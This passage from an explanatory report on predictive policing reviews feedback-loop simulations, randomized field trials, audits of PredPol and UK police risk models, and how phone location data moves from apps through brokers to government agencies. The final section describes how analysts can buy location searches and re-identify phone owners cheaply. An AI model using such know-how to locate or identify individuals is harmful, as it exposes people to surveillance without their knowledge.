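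Bias often grew, but racial gaps shrank in some settings. This happened only when the neighborhoods that started with the most police were not the ones gaining patrols. Semsar and colleagues suspect that these gaps would have reached zero and then reversed if the simulation had run longer. In the urn model, crime rates never change, so the drift always favors the same district. In the Baltimore data, the locations of crimes changed during the year, and newly reported crimes could draw officers to different neighborhoods.

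The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but toward white neighborhoods in most settings, including Mount Vernon and Canton, when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model matter. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) had attributed the problem to the model. Chapman's team scattered invented crimes at random across 1,600 cells, and a PredPol-type system still produced hotspots within a 40-day simulation. No hotspots formed when the team turned off the feedback. Semsar and colleagues answer that this simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so limited police numbers could explain the hotspots.

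### How officers and residents respond

In the Baltimore simulation, patrols never prevent a crime. Real patrols might deter burglars, so that residents report fewer burglaries, the street's score falls and the officers move on, which would counteract the feedback loop. Officers might also be more alert in an area that software has flagged and find more crime there, which would strengthen the loop. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* notes that there is little evidence on the causal effects of local police presence, and even less on whether they differ by race. Police tend to go where crime is already high, so it is hard to separate the effect of their presence from the crime that drew them there. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a framework for simulating such loops, describes its aim as finding which design choices matter, "not what exactly will happen" in a particular place.

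It is also uncertain whether the loop occurs when the data come from residents. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglaries, so any loop would direct patrols toward places where people call the police. Two of the three had helped develop PredPol's algorithm, and the paper's randomized trial tested for bias in arrests, not for a long-term loop. But *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) supports their emphasis on public reports, attributing around 80 percent of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6 percent to police at the scene. Oakland's drug records are a poor guide to burglary, since a drug sale rarely has a victim who will call the police.

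Predictions based on residents' reports can still be biased. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and used only victims' reports to predict hotspots. The software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, whatever the true level of crime, so some high-crime areas would have received too few patrols. The simulation did not include police deployment, so a feedback loop could not have caused this bias.

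A feedback loop could form if patrols changed residents' willingness to call the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that residents report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. Heavy patrols that damaged trust could reduce calls and make a neighborhood look safer than it was, while patrols that residents welcomed could have the opposite effect. To find out which happens, researchers would have to track patrols and calls in the same neighborhoods over time and compare both with surveys of victims.

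## Field trials of crime prediction

Simulations have to assume how officers and burglars respond to a forecast, and field trials can test those assumptions. Many departments relied on weaker evidence. The R Street Institute reports that when Atlanta's police piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime there fell by 8 and 9 percent while rising in the zones without it. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because crime can fall in one part of a city for many reasons. A randomized trial addresses this problem by randomly selecting where or when police use the software.

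### Los Angeles and Kent

The main favorable result comes from PredPol's own developers. Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. The algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes on the map for a shift, and a random draw decided which map officers would use that day. The two maps looked identical, and neither officers nor their commanders knew which one was in use. Officers went to the boxes when they had time and decided what to do there. They used the algorithm's maps on 249 days and the analysts' maps on 261.

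To measure accuracy, the researchers checked each method on days when officers did not have its map. In the Southwest division, 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars happened in the algorithm's boxes and 2.1 percent in the analyst's. In a separate 58-day test in Kent, England, officers received neither map. The algorithm predicted 9.8 percent of crimes in one district, compared with the analyst's 6.8 percent, and 6.8 percent in the other, compared with 4.0 percent. The Kent test measured only accuracy, although R Street's review credits it with reducing crime.

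The paper's best-known finding is that the algorithm's patrols in Los Angeles reduced crime by 7.4 percent. The researchers estimated how daily crime changed with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, each division had an estimated 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the 58 expected if nobody had patrolled the boxes. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 percent for the reduction. The estimated effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and was not statistically significant.

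The 7.4 percent effect of the algorithm's patrols is therefore relative to no patrols in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programs, wrongly presents it as an improvement on the analysts' patrols. Mohler and colleagues do not report a test of the difference between the two effects. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that, if the two kinds of map worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 40 percent of the time. The raw totals were also similar. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst.

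There are two other reasons to doubt the figure. First, the trial assigned maps to officers at random, but not the time they spent in the boxes. On a day with many burglaries, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the boxes, so patrols could appear to reduce crime even if they had no effect. Second, the effect is surprisingly large. If only about 5 percent of a division's crime happens in the boxes, patrols must prevent a good deal of crime elsewhere to cut the total by 7.4 percent. Mohler and colleagues suggest that offenders who see an officer may lie low for hours. This is possible, but the trial did not measure it.

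Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol. Five of the paper's seven authors owned stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trials. They disclosed all this on the first page. These ties don't invalidate a randomized trial, but they make independent replication more important.

Brantingham and colleagues later used arrest records from the Los Angeles trials to test for racial bias. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but not that either was fair, because both could have sent officers to the same neighborhoods too often.

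### Shreveport

RAND's 2014 evaluation covered a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, of software that the police department had built. The RAND researchers had no stake in the software. Each month, the model estimated the chance that each 400-foot square would have at least one property crime. Police colored squares orange if the chance was above 40 percent and red if it was above 60 percent. Three randomly chosen districts used these maps, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial compared forecasting with conventional hot spots policing.

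Over seven months of 2012, property crime was lower than in the same months of 2011 by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast group and about 24 in the other group. The difference of 16 crimes had a standard error of 53.6, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a fall in crime of around 30 percent or more.

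The districts used the forecasts differently because the monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. In two districts, officers with no routine calls to answer stopped people for minor violations and asked residents about recent burglaries. The third concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers still had to answer calls. In the first four months, crime in the first two districts fell by 35 percent relative to their comparison districts. RAND warned against reading much into this because the trend later reversed and similar gaps had appeared in earlier years.

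### Chicago's list

Chicago tried predicting risk for individual people. In March 2013, its police put 426 people on the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which was described as a list of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, although the model estimated their risk of being murdered. The model counted how often police had arrested each person alongside someone who was later murdered, and also looked for connections to murder victims through a shared associate.

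Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, could not randomize who went on the list because the department would not allow it. They built a comparison group from 17,754 people with links to murder victims, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. After weighting, the group provided about as much statistical information as 273 people. The people on the list still had higher risk scores, so the team adjusted for the difference.

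Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or murder, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. After the list began, the city had about four fewer murders a month, with a 95 percent range of 0.2 to 7.6. But the decline had started before the list did, and the researchers found similar drops when they tested false starting dates.

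Listed people may have committed more shootings for reasons the comparison did not account for. Or, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings, although the model behind it was designed to identify likely victims.

The department gave its commanders little idea of what else to do with the list. The researchers observed 48 presentations at its crime-strategy meetings, and in more than two-thirds nobody mentioned the list. Fewer than one in five included any guidance from senior officers. One suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offenses, because they would soon be released, and to find ways to detain them for longer. The researchers saw no evidence of follow-up at the meetings, so the study is weak evidence of what a sustained effort might have achieved. The program still grew, and by 2016, according to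 R Street, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention. Chicago ended it in 2019.

### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. A program called HunchLab chose three 500-foot squares a day in each district, using past crimes and information such as housing density and the distance to the nearest school. The team randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the squares at roll call. Two other groups also had a car dedicated to the squares for an eight-hour shift, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group policed as usual, without access to the forecasts. One three-month phase in 2015 covered property crime, and a second covered violent crime after the team randomly reassigned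 the districts.

Property crime was 31 percent lower than expected in and around the squares patrolled by a marked car. It was 40 percent lower than expected in the eight hours after the shift ended, so offenders did not appear to be waiting for the car to leave. The other approaches made no meaningful difference, and some of the results showed more violent crime than expected.

In *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, a chapter of the National Academies' workshop record (2025), Ratcliffe explains that the 31 percent reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that such small areas made it hard to achieve statistical power, and CrimeSolutions rates the program "No Effects". Even if the reduction was real, the software may not have caused it. The comparison districts had neither the forecasts nor a dedicated car, and sending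 a car to squares chosen from an ordinary crime map might have worked as well.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is dosage, the amount of time officers spent in the boxes. In Los Angeles, they averaged 31 minutes per box per day. In Shreveport, overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after the third month, as officers fell ill, took leave or chose more attractive overtime. Philadelphia's police cars had no tracking devices, so researchers joined officers on 101 shifts. They found it unrealistic for a car to stay inside a box little bigger than a city block, especially with so many one-way streets. HunchLab's makers had heard from another city that officers got bored returning to the same place, so the software varied the boxes slightly at random, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate.

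Low crime counts are harder to fix. A forecast is more useful to a patrol officer if it covers a small area and a short time, but fewer crimes occur within those limits. In Philadelphia's comparison districts, about 40 percent of daytime shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district, let alone in three small squares. A trial with larger areas would have more crimes to count, but it would include crimes that the patrols could not have prevented, making any effect in the squares harder to see.

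The results also depend on what police would have done without the software. The Los Angeles analysts mostly followed the latest crimes. Only 27 percent of their boxes stayed in the same place the next day, while the algorithm's hardly moved. The analysts' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a simple map of the past week's crime. PredPol used a year of records, so some of its advantage may have come from the longer record rather than its earthquake formula. Mohler and colleagues cite tests on past data in which similar models beat standard hot spot maps, but their field trial did not compare PredPol's patrols with patrols based on a map of the past year's crime.

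Forecasts made no detectable difference in Shreveport's trial, which compared them with conventional maps. The forecast squares hardly changed from month to month, and officers shown a new map told RAND's researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial, says future research should test how patrol locations differ when officers use forecasts rather than hot spot maps.

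### How researchers read the trials now

Lee's review, which he presented to the National Academies workshop, includes six real-world randomized studies, which found effects ranging from none to moderate. They include the Shreveport and Philadelphia trials but not the PredPol trial. One concerned traffic crashes rather than crime. Only three checked whether offenders moved elsewhere (displacement), although R Street says all six did. Lee concluded that predictive policing can reduce crime, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about it.

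R Street's July 2026 review still relies heavily on the Los Angeles, Shreveport and Chicago studies. It puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category and argues that, where place-based prediction has worked, it is hard to tell what the algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map." R Street is more positive about risk terrain modeling, which maps features that encourage crime, such as liquor stores and vacant buildings. People other than police can act on these maps. The National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025) describes a project in Newark that used one to start discussions with residents and then installed lighting, after which certain violent crimes decreased. The project was not a controlled trial, but street lighting gives police no new information about anyone.

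In the National Academies' *Moving Forward* (2025), Weisburd observes that police often adopt programs based on a single study. The economist Jens Ludwig calls for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and for trials that measure outcomes besides crime, such as residents' opinions of the police.

### Effects the trials did not measure

These studies measured crime and arrests over a few months to a year. None of them tested whether police or political leaders gained power. The Los Angeles design could not have detected a loss of oversight, because the same police chief, city council and courts were in charge on both algorithm days and analyst days.

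Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Shreveport trial showed that a department could police a city with far fewer people. In Los Angeles, PredPol saved each analyst the one and a half to two hours a day spent choosing boxes, but officers still had to patrol them. In Shreveport, producing the forecasts by hand took so much work that RAND thought it could not be sustained for more than about six months.

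Shreveport's police also collected more usable information about residents. Officers filled in cards about people they stopped and questioned. The department normally kept these cards in a filing cabinet, but for the trial, staff entered them into a computer and marked the interview locations on the daily maps. Officers in the forecast districts submitted 786 cards in seven months. The department could search those records for a burglary suspect or anyone else its officers had questioned, whether or not the forecasts prevented any crime.

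## Audits of prediction systems in police use

Researchers need a prediction system's forecasts, scores and patrol logs to audit it, but most police departments refuse to release them. The Markup asked 43 agencies for records of stops, arrests, use of force and patrols, and only two supplied every type. Auditors have therefore examined the systems whose records became available through a security lapse, a records request or an official order, and the error rates of those systems may not be typical.

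### PredPol's open server

In 2020, a link on the Los Angeles police website led reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo to an unsecured server where PredPol stored its daily maps for dozens of customers. For their 2021 audit, the reporters kept only American city and county agencies with at least six months of data, and removed predictions made outside contract dates. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies.

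They counted the predictions in each census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, and compared the most-targeted 5 percent of block groups with the whole jurisdiction. In 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted block groups than in the jurisdiction overall. The same was true of Latino residents in 21 jurisdictions, white residents in 8, and households earning less than $45,000 in 27. The correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of residents was fairly weak, with a median of 0.16 across jurisdictions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

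The software predicted crime at some places again and again. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted an assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol replied that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeated predictions.

The audit compared predictions with where people live, not with where crime happens. One of the reporters, Surya Mattu, acknowledged to Numlock News that crime isn't spread equally across a city. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that heavily targeted areas were simply those where residents reported more crime. The disparities alone don't show whether he was right. Crime reports also have their own bias. Federal surveys cited by The Markup found that white victims of violence were less likely to call the police than Black or Latino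 victims. A fair test would therefore compare predictions with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a victim survey.

In 2018, PredPol's own founders calculated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents if the city had used the company's algorithm. They also found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the predictions less accurate. MacDonald said the company didn't adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. He said the company also didn't send the study to its police customers because it was independent academic work.

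The leaked files also showed customers using the software for new purposes, which critics call function creep. PredPol advised against forecasting drug crime, but four of the 38 agencies forecast it anyway. One customer abroad was using the software to predict protests in Bahrain. The Markup left this case out of its analysis and did not report whether anyone acted on the forecasts. PredPol's formula is not specific to crime, so a customer can use it to forecast demonstrations instead of burglaries.

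### Plainfield's hit rate

The 2021 audit did not test accuracy because only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough data on where officers went. Without that data, auditors cannot tell whether a predicted crime did not occur because the forecast was wrong or because officers visited the square and deterred someone.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested 23,631 PredPol predictions from February to December 2018, after excluding 129 that officers had visited. It counted a prediction as correct if the police had a report of the predicted type of crime in that square during that shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. It used squares 600 feet wide instead of PredPol's 500, which favored the software. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and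 0.1 percent for burglaries.

The success rate was low in large part because the software made 80 predictions a day, while the city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days. Even if each crime had fallen in exactly one predicted square, the success rate would have been 1.4 percent. Recall, the share of crimes that the software anticipated, is more informative here. It was also low, at 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent.

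The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but a rough calculation suggests that this is too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 of the 600-foot squares. If its 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly over the city and the 297 days, a randomly placed square would have contained one during a shift about 0.05 percent of the time. Random placement would have produced about three correct predictions out of 5,722, while the software produced 32. For burglaries, the software was only two or three times as good as chance.

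Choosing locations at random is too easy to beat, because crime clusters. In Seattle, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. A prediction system should instead be compared with a plain map of the previous year's crimes, using the same number of squares, the same shifts and the same rule for counting a success. The Markup didn't make that comparison, so its audit shows that an officer following the predictions would nearly always have found nothing, but not that a cheaper method would have done better.

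Plainfield's officers apparently didn't follow PredPol's predictions. Captain David Guarino said the department rarely used the software, if at all, after paying $20,500 for the first year and agreeing to pay $15,500 for the second. But PredPol's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol its boxes. The contract and testimonial alone would have suggested that the software was directing the city's patrols.

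### Lists in Los Angeles and Pasco County

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General could search the police department's databases and interview its staff for its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). It found 637 people in the database for Operation LASER, a points program meant to identify the most violent offenders. But of the 255 people with a detailed breakdown of their points, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime.

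The points often had not determined who went on the list. The auditors visited eight of the city's police areas. Two didn't use the points at all, and five took names informally from officers. Three areas calculated the points for those names afterward so that they could enter them in the database. To anyone reading the database, those names would have looked as if they had been selected by a calculation, though officers had chosen them.

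The list affected most people on it less than its critics feared. Officers failed to find listed people in about 70 percent of attempts to contact them or check their parole or probation compliance. The inspector general's office couldn't tell whether about half of the recorded activity, including most of the arrests, was related to the program. The city attorney had approved a warning that being on the list was not grounds for a stop, but one area's bulletins instead included an instruction to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

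The auditors also examined PredPol, which the department used to predict car thefts and thefts from cars. In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to the boxes it marked on the map, and 74 percent lasted less than a minute. The department had two systems for measuring time in the boxes. For the Devonshire area in 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. The auditors could not determine whether the software reduced crime. The department later told reporters that it would end the list, and it dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget.

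The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, acted on its list far more persistently. The Markup summarizes a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, which found that the office had sent deputies more than 12,500 times to check on people its software had flagged as likely to offend, and that deputies had visited their homes repeatedly. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, many of them with only one or two previous arrests. These figures don't include the share of people on the list who went on to offend, but the visits burdened families whether or not the forecasts were right. The visits could also have created a feedback loop.

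### Bristol's shared database

The most detailed audit of person-based prediction concerns Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol in southwest England. Wilding and Burgess investigated the force for Liberty Investigates and WIRED in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026), using hundreds of pages obtained through public-records requests. Liberty Investigates belongs to Liberty, a civil-rights group that campaigns for tighter rules on such tools and supports a legal challenge to the force. But many of the investigation's most critical passages draw on the force's own data and on a review the council commissioned.

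Avon and Somerset Police created at least 23 models to predict events such as burglary, domestic abuse and failure to appear in court. According to the force's web page *Data science*, it has deployed 40 to 50 since 2013. In 2016, the force and Bristol City Council also launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million current and former residents. The database has included police intelligence, mental health records, housing status, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The models scored thousands of people in the database, but not everyone, although a police data scientist told an event in 2022 that the method produced "a lovely risk score for everybody".

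The council and the police didn't ask residents for consent but relied on "legal gateways", rules that let public bodies share data when they need it to carry out a legal duty such as protecting children. Gary Davies, the former police officer who ran the project for the council, argued that asking for consent would have been misleading because the authorities had to keep the records anyway. His purpose was reasonable, since a school might notice a child's absences while the police knew about violence at home, and neither fact alone would be enough to get the child help.

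Two of the models scored children's risk of exploitation, one for sexual exploitation and the other for criminal exploitation, such as gangs using children to carry drugs. The sexual exploitation model was trained on anonymized records of about 1,000 abused children, supplied by the charity Barnardo's. Going missing, being absent from school and having mental health problems all raised a child's score, and the model also used information about whom the child knew. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that social workers used the models to set priorities, police used them to look for possible abusers, and school safeguarding staff could see the scores in an app. Police could therefore draw on records created when families asked for housing support or free school meals. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen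 staff from the police and local councils, described function creep, with the systems taking in more data and being used beyond their original purposes.

Trying to expand the models' use also damaged them. The force wanted to profile children across all five council areas it covered, but couldn't agree with the other councils on sharing data. It rebuilt the models using only police data, which covered victims and suspects but not school absences or family circumstances. Council staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable had disappeared from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offenses were scoring lower than burglars. By June 2023, the council had stopped using both models, which staff called "not fit for operational use".

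That year, the nonprofit Social Finance reviewed the project for Bristol and a neighboring council. It found that the shared database helped child protection staff respond sooner, but called the risk scores the project's "weakest element". The reviewers wanted to test the models but couldn't because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why they abandoned the models.

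Davies says the scores did little harm because staff neither understood nor valued them, and most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers. The council says analytics never replaced professional judgment. Staff comments in the review partly support this, since several said they had stopped trusting the scores. But without the code or any record of how staff used the scores, nobody can now check which children the models missed or wrongly flagged.

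### The force's performance scores

The force also gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. At their request, the auditing firm Eticas reviewed the data and found that most models had low precision. The burglary model's precision was below 10 percent for more than three years, so over nine in ten of the people it flagged would not go on to offend. Some models' scores shifted sharply over time, which Eticas considered a sign of poor management.

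The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept testing it against an old file nobody had deleted. If so, the worst figure in the audit is not evidence of how police treated anyone. In general, auditors can't tell from performance scores whether officers ever saw a model's results. The force added that it updates or switches off models that perform badly, and that an officer always makes the final decision.

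The force's answers about oversight were weaker. Its website says that a data science ethics group reviews every project, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no potential ethical issue had arisen with any model. To show that it checked for bias, the force supplied a screenshot comparing the average scores of white people and people of color. Eticas pointed out that similar averages don't rule out discrimination. A model could give two groups the same average score and still wrongly flag members of one group much more often.

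The main system still in use is the Offender Management App, designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that it scored around 250,000 people from 1 to 100. Avon and Somerset Police published the current model's results in *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025). Recall was 0.339, so the model flagged about one in three of those who went on to offend. Precision was 0.755, so about one in four of the people it flagged did not go on to offend. Accuracy, the share of all people it classified correctly, was 99.2 percent.

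Suppose 1,000 people will offend. The model flags about 333 of them and misses 667. Those 333 are three-quarters of everyone flagged, so the model flags 444 people in total, including 111 who won't offend. It therefore makes 778 mistakes. If those are 0.75 percent of its classifications, it must be scoring about 103,000 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 333 | 667 |
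| Won't offend | 111 | about 102,000 |

The accuracy figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because only about 1 percent of the people scored go on to offend, and a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99 percent of the time. Precision, the share of flagged people who go on to offend, is a better guide. At 75 percent, it is far above the roughly 1 percent that officers would get by choosing names at random. Officers using the list would still miss most offenders and wrongly suspect 111 people.

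These figures may not be reliable, however. The force also published a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71 for the model. This coefficient, a single score that takes account of every cell in the table, can't be higher than the square root of precision times recall, which here is 0.51. Either at least one figure is wrong or the figures come from different tests. If the precision and the coefficient are both right, the model flags at least two-thirds of offenders instead of one-third. The figures for six of the eight other models on the force's list conflict in the same way.

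It is also unclear what counts as offending. One of the force's related models uses the number of crimes police have linked to a person, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025). If police also test the predictions against such links, watching flagged people more closely could lead officers to link them to more crimes. Measured precision would then rise without any improvement in the forecast.

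None of these scores can show whether the system prevents crime. The BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief* reports that Andy Marsh, then the chief constable, said it did. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare Avon and Somerset with similar areas that didn't have the apps.

### The rest of Britain

Avon and Somerset is unusual mainly for how much it has disclosed. In 2025, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* reported that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used technology to try to predict crime, and named 33 of them. The count combines forces that map hotspots with those that score individuals, and it doesn't measure how heavily any force relies on its tools. *England and Wales*, an August 2026 article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, cites academic research that found another force, West Yorkshire Police, using software to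 score people's likelihood of reoffending.

Statewatch had earlier used records requests to uncover a project in which the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and two police forces were using official data to try to identify people at risk of committing murder (*UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*). The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project, then renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". Statewatch says the data covered people with no convictions and included information about self-harm. Dodd reported in the Guardian that officials strongly denied using data on unconvicted people.

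According to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*, the ministry said the project was only research into whether better analysis could improve the risk assessments that prisons and probation services already make. The documents are good evidence that the government explored such predictions without telling the public, but they don't show that a score affected how officials treated anyone.

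### Finding out about a score

People can't challenge a forecast they don't know about. Local advocates in at least six cities that used PredPol told The Markup they hadn't known their police had it. One was a pastor who had chaired his city's task force on diversity and inclusion. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said nobody tells its members when a prediction leads to charges. Prosecutors may not know either, since none of those polled by their national association had heard of a case in which a prediction played a part. If judges never learn that software sent an officer to a street, they can't rule on whether it should have. In Los Angeles, four of the eight police areas that auditors visited sent letters to the people on their lists, and the other four told them nothing.

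People in Britain have a legal right to request information from police forces, but answers can take a long time. The ICO, the national information regulator, ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025) that the force had broken freedom-of-information law by failing to answer parts of a request about its reoffending model. The force's public statements can also be confusing. Its data science page says that none of its tools assess how likely someone is to commit a crime, but its list of models describes one as measuring "risk of reoffending".

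John Pegram leads a group in Bristol that monitors the police. He was convicted of assault for striking an officer at a 2017 anti-fascist protest, though the officer agreed that it appeared to be an accident. In early 2024, he asked the force how it was using his data, and it refused to say. It confirmed that he was in the Offender Management App only months later, after he had hired lawyers. There is no evidence that the police added him because of his activism, and the conviction could explain why he was included. But he couldn't rule out his activism as the reason, because the force wouldn't tell him what his profile contained. In 2025, it said that he had no risk score because police had not linked him to any offense in the previous two years. He still doesn't know what other information the app holds about him or whether officers see it when they stop him.

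## How personal data reaches government buyers

Avon and Somerset Police built its models from records that public bodies already held. American agencies can also buy records that companies collected for advertising. The best-documented example is phone location data, which typically passes from an ordinary app through several brokers to a database that government analysts can search.

### From an app to an analyst

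Weather, navigation and coupon apps ask for permission to use a phone's location, and many need it to work. Once an app has the location, its developer is generally free to share it. In 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used news investigations, contracts and congressional inquiries to trace where the data goes after that.

Some brokers pay developers to include a software development kit in their apps. This is ready-made code that sends the phone's location to the broker whenever the app has access to it, which for some apps is whenever the phone is on. The broker X-Mode paid 3 cents a month for each American user. At that rate, an app with 100,000 American users would earn its developer $36,000 a year.

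Brokers can also get locations from real-time bidding, the automatic auction of an advertising slot. When someone opens an app that shows ads, an advertising company working with the app sends a bid request to potential buyers. The request can include the type of phone, its location and the user's browsing history, according to Project Salt Box's *To locate targets, ICE turns to the industry tracking Americans' phones*. OpenRTB, the industry's standard format, has fields for the app's name and the phone's model, internet address, latitude, longitude and advertising ID. The auction takes less than a tenth of a second and may involve thousands of companies.

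Companies bidding for an online ad slot receive personal data about the person who would see the ad, which they need to decide what the slot is worth. Losing bidders receive the data too, so a company can join the auctions just to collect it. In 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Mobilewalla of doing this without ever placing an ad. Mobilewalla had records on more than a billion people, and an estimated 60 percent of its data came from the auctions.

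Outsiders find it much harder to trace data taken from ad auctions than data collected by code inside apps, because a company that copies bid requests leaves nothing in the app for them to find. Researchers could find X-Mode's code by examining apps, and in 2020 the news site Motherboard revealed that it was in dozens of them, including the prayer app Muslim Pro. Apple and Google then banned apps that contained it.

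Brokers also buy from one another. In 2020, Martin Gundersen, a journalist at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, installed two navigation apps and one called Funny Weather, then used European privacy law to request his data from the companies that held it. Funny Weather had sold his location to a broker called Predicio, which sold it to Gravy Analytics, a larger company that combined data from many brokers. The navigation apps' data reached Gravy through Predicio and another broker. All of it reached Venntel, a Gravy subsidiary that sold data to US agencies. According to its government contracts, Venntel had data from more than 80,000 apps. Most of those apps' developers had probably never heard of the company.

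Babel Street, a contractor that also sells software for searching social media, reportedly bought all its location data from Venntel and resold access through a product called Locate X. An analyst could draw a boundary around a building and see which phones had been inside it and where else they had gone in previous months. Venntel offered similar searches on its own website, at around $20,000 for 12,000 searches.

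At that rate, an official could find the homes of everyone at Nora Vance's tenants' meeting for about $22. One search of the church basement would list 12 phones, and 12 more searches would show where each phone spent the night. This assumes that every phone had an app that reported its location during the meeting, but it gives an idea of how little a search cost once an agency had paid for access.

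### Putting a name to a phone

As in Nora's case, an analyst can identify a phone's owner by comparing the phone's locations at night and during working hours with address and employment records. Police tools can show both locations, as Bill Budington, a technologist at EFF, explained in an NPR story carried by KIOS, *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant*. Forty people might live in Nora's building and twenty might work at the bus depot, but she is probably the only person who does both.

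In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of phone company records that showed the nearest antenna and the hour for 1.5 million customers. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 percent of people, and two were enough for more than half. The share falls only slightly in larger populations. In 2021, de Montjoye and two co-authors estimated that four points would still single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million.

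These studies measured only whether a trail was unique. To identify the person who left it, an analyst needs another record, such as a home address, that places a known person at some of the same points. Apps can record a phone's position much more precisely than an antenna can, which makes matching easier, but they may record it only occasionally. The IRS tried to follow individual suspects with Venntel's data and gave up because it couldn't find them in it.

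The data can reveal a lot about the people it covers. In a sales demonstration reported in 2022, the company Anomaly 6 found 183 phones that had visited the headquarters of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. It tracked one suspected intelligence officer around the United States, to an airfield in Jordan and back home. The company presumably chose an example that worked, but the target had more reason than most people to hide their movements.

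Sellers can remove some sensitive places from the data. Penlink, which sells phone-tracking software to police and federal agencies, told NPR that its suppliers filter out hospitals, schools and religious institutions. Such a filter might hide Nora's visits to the church basement, but not where she sleeps and works, so an analyst could still identify her phone. If the association met in a café, the filter wouldn't hide the meetings.

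### Border and immigration agencies

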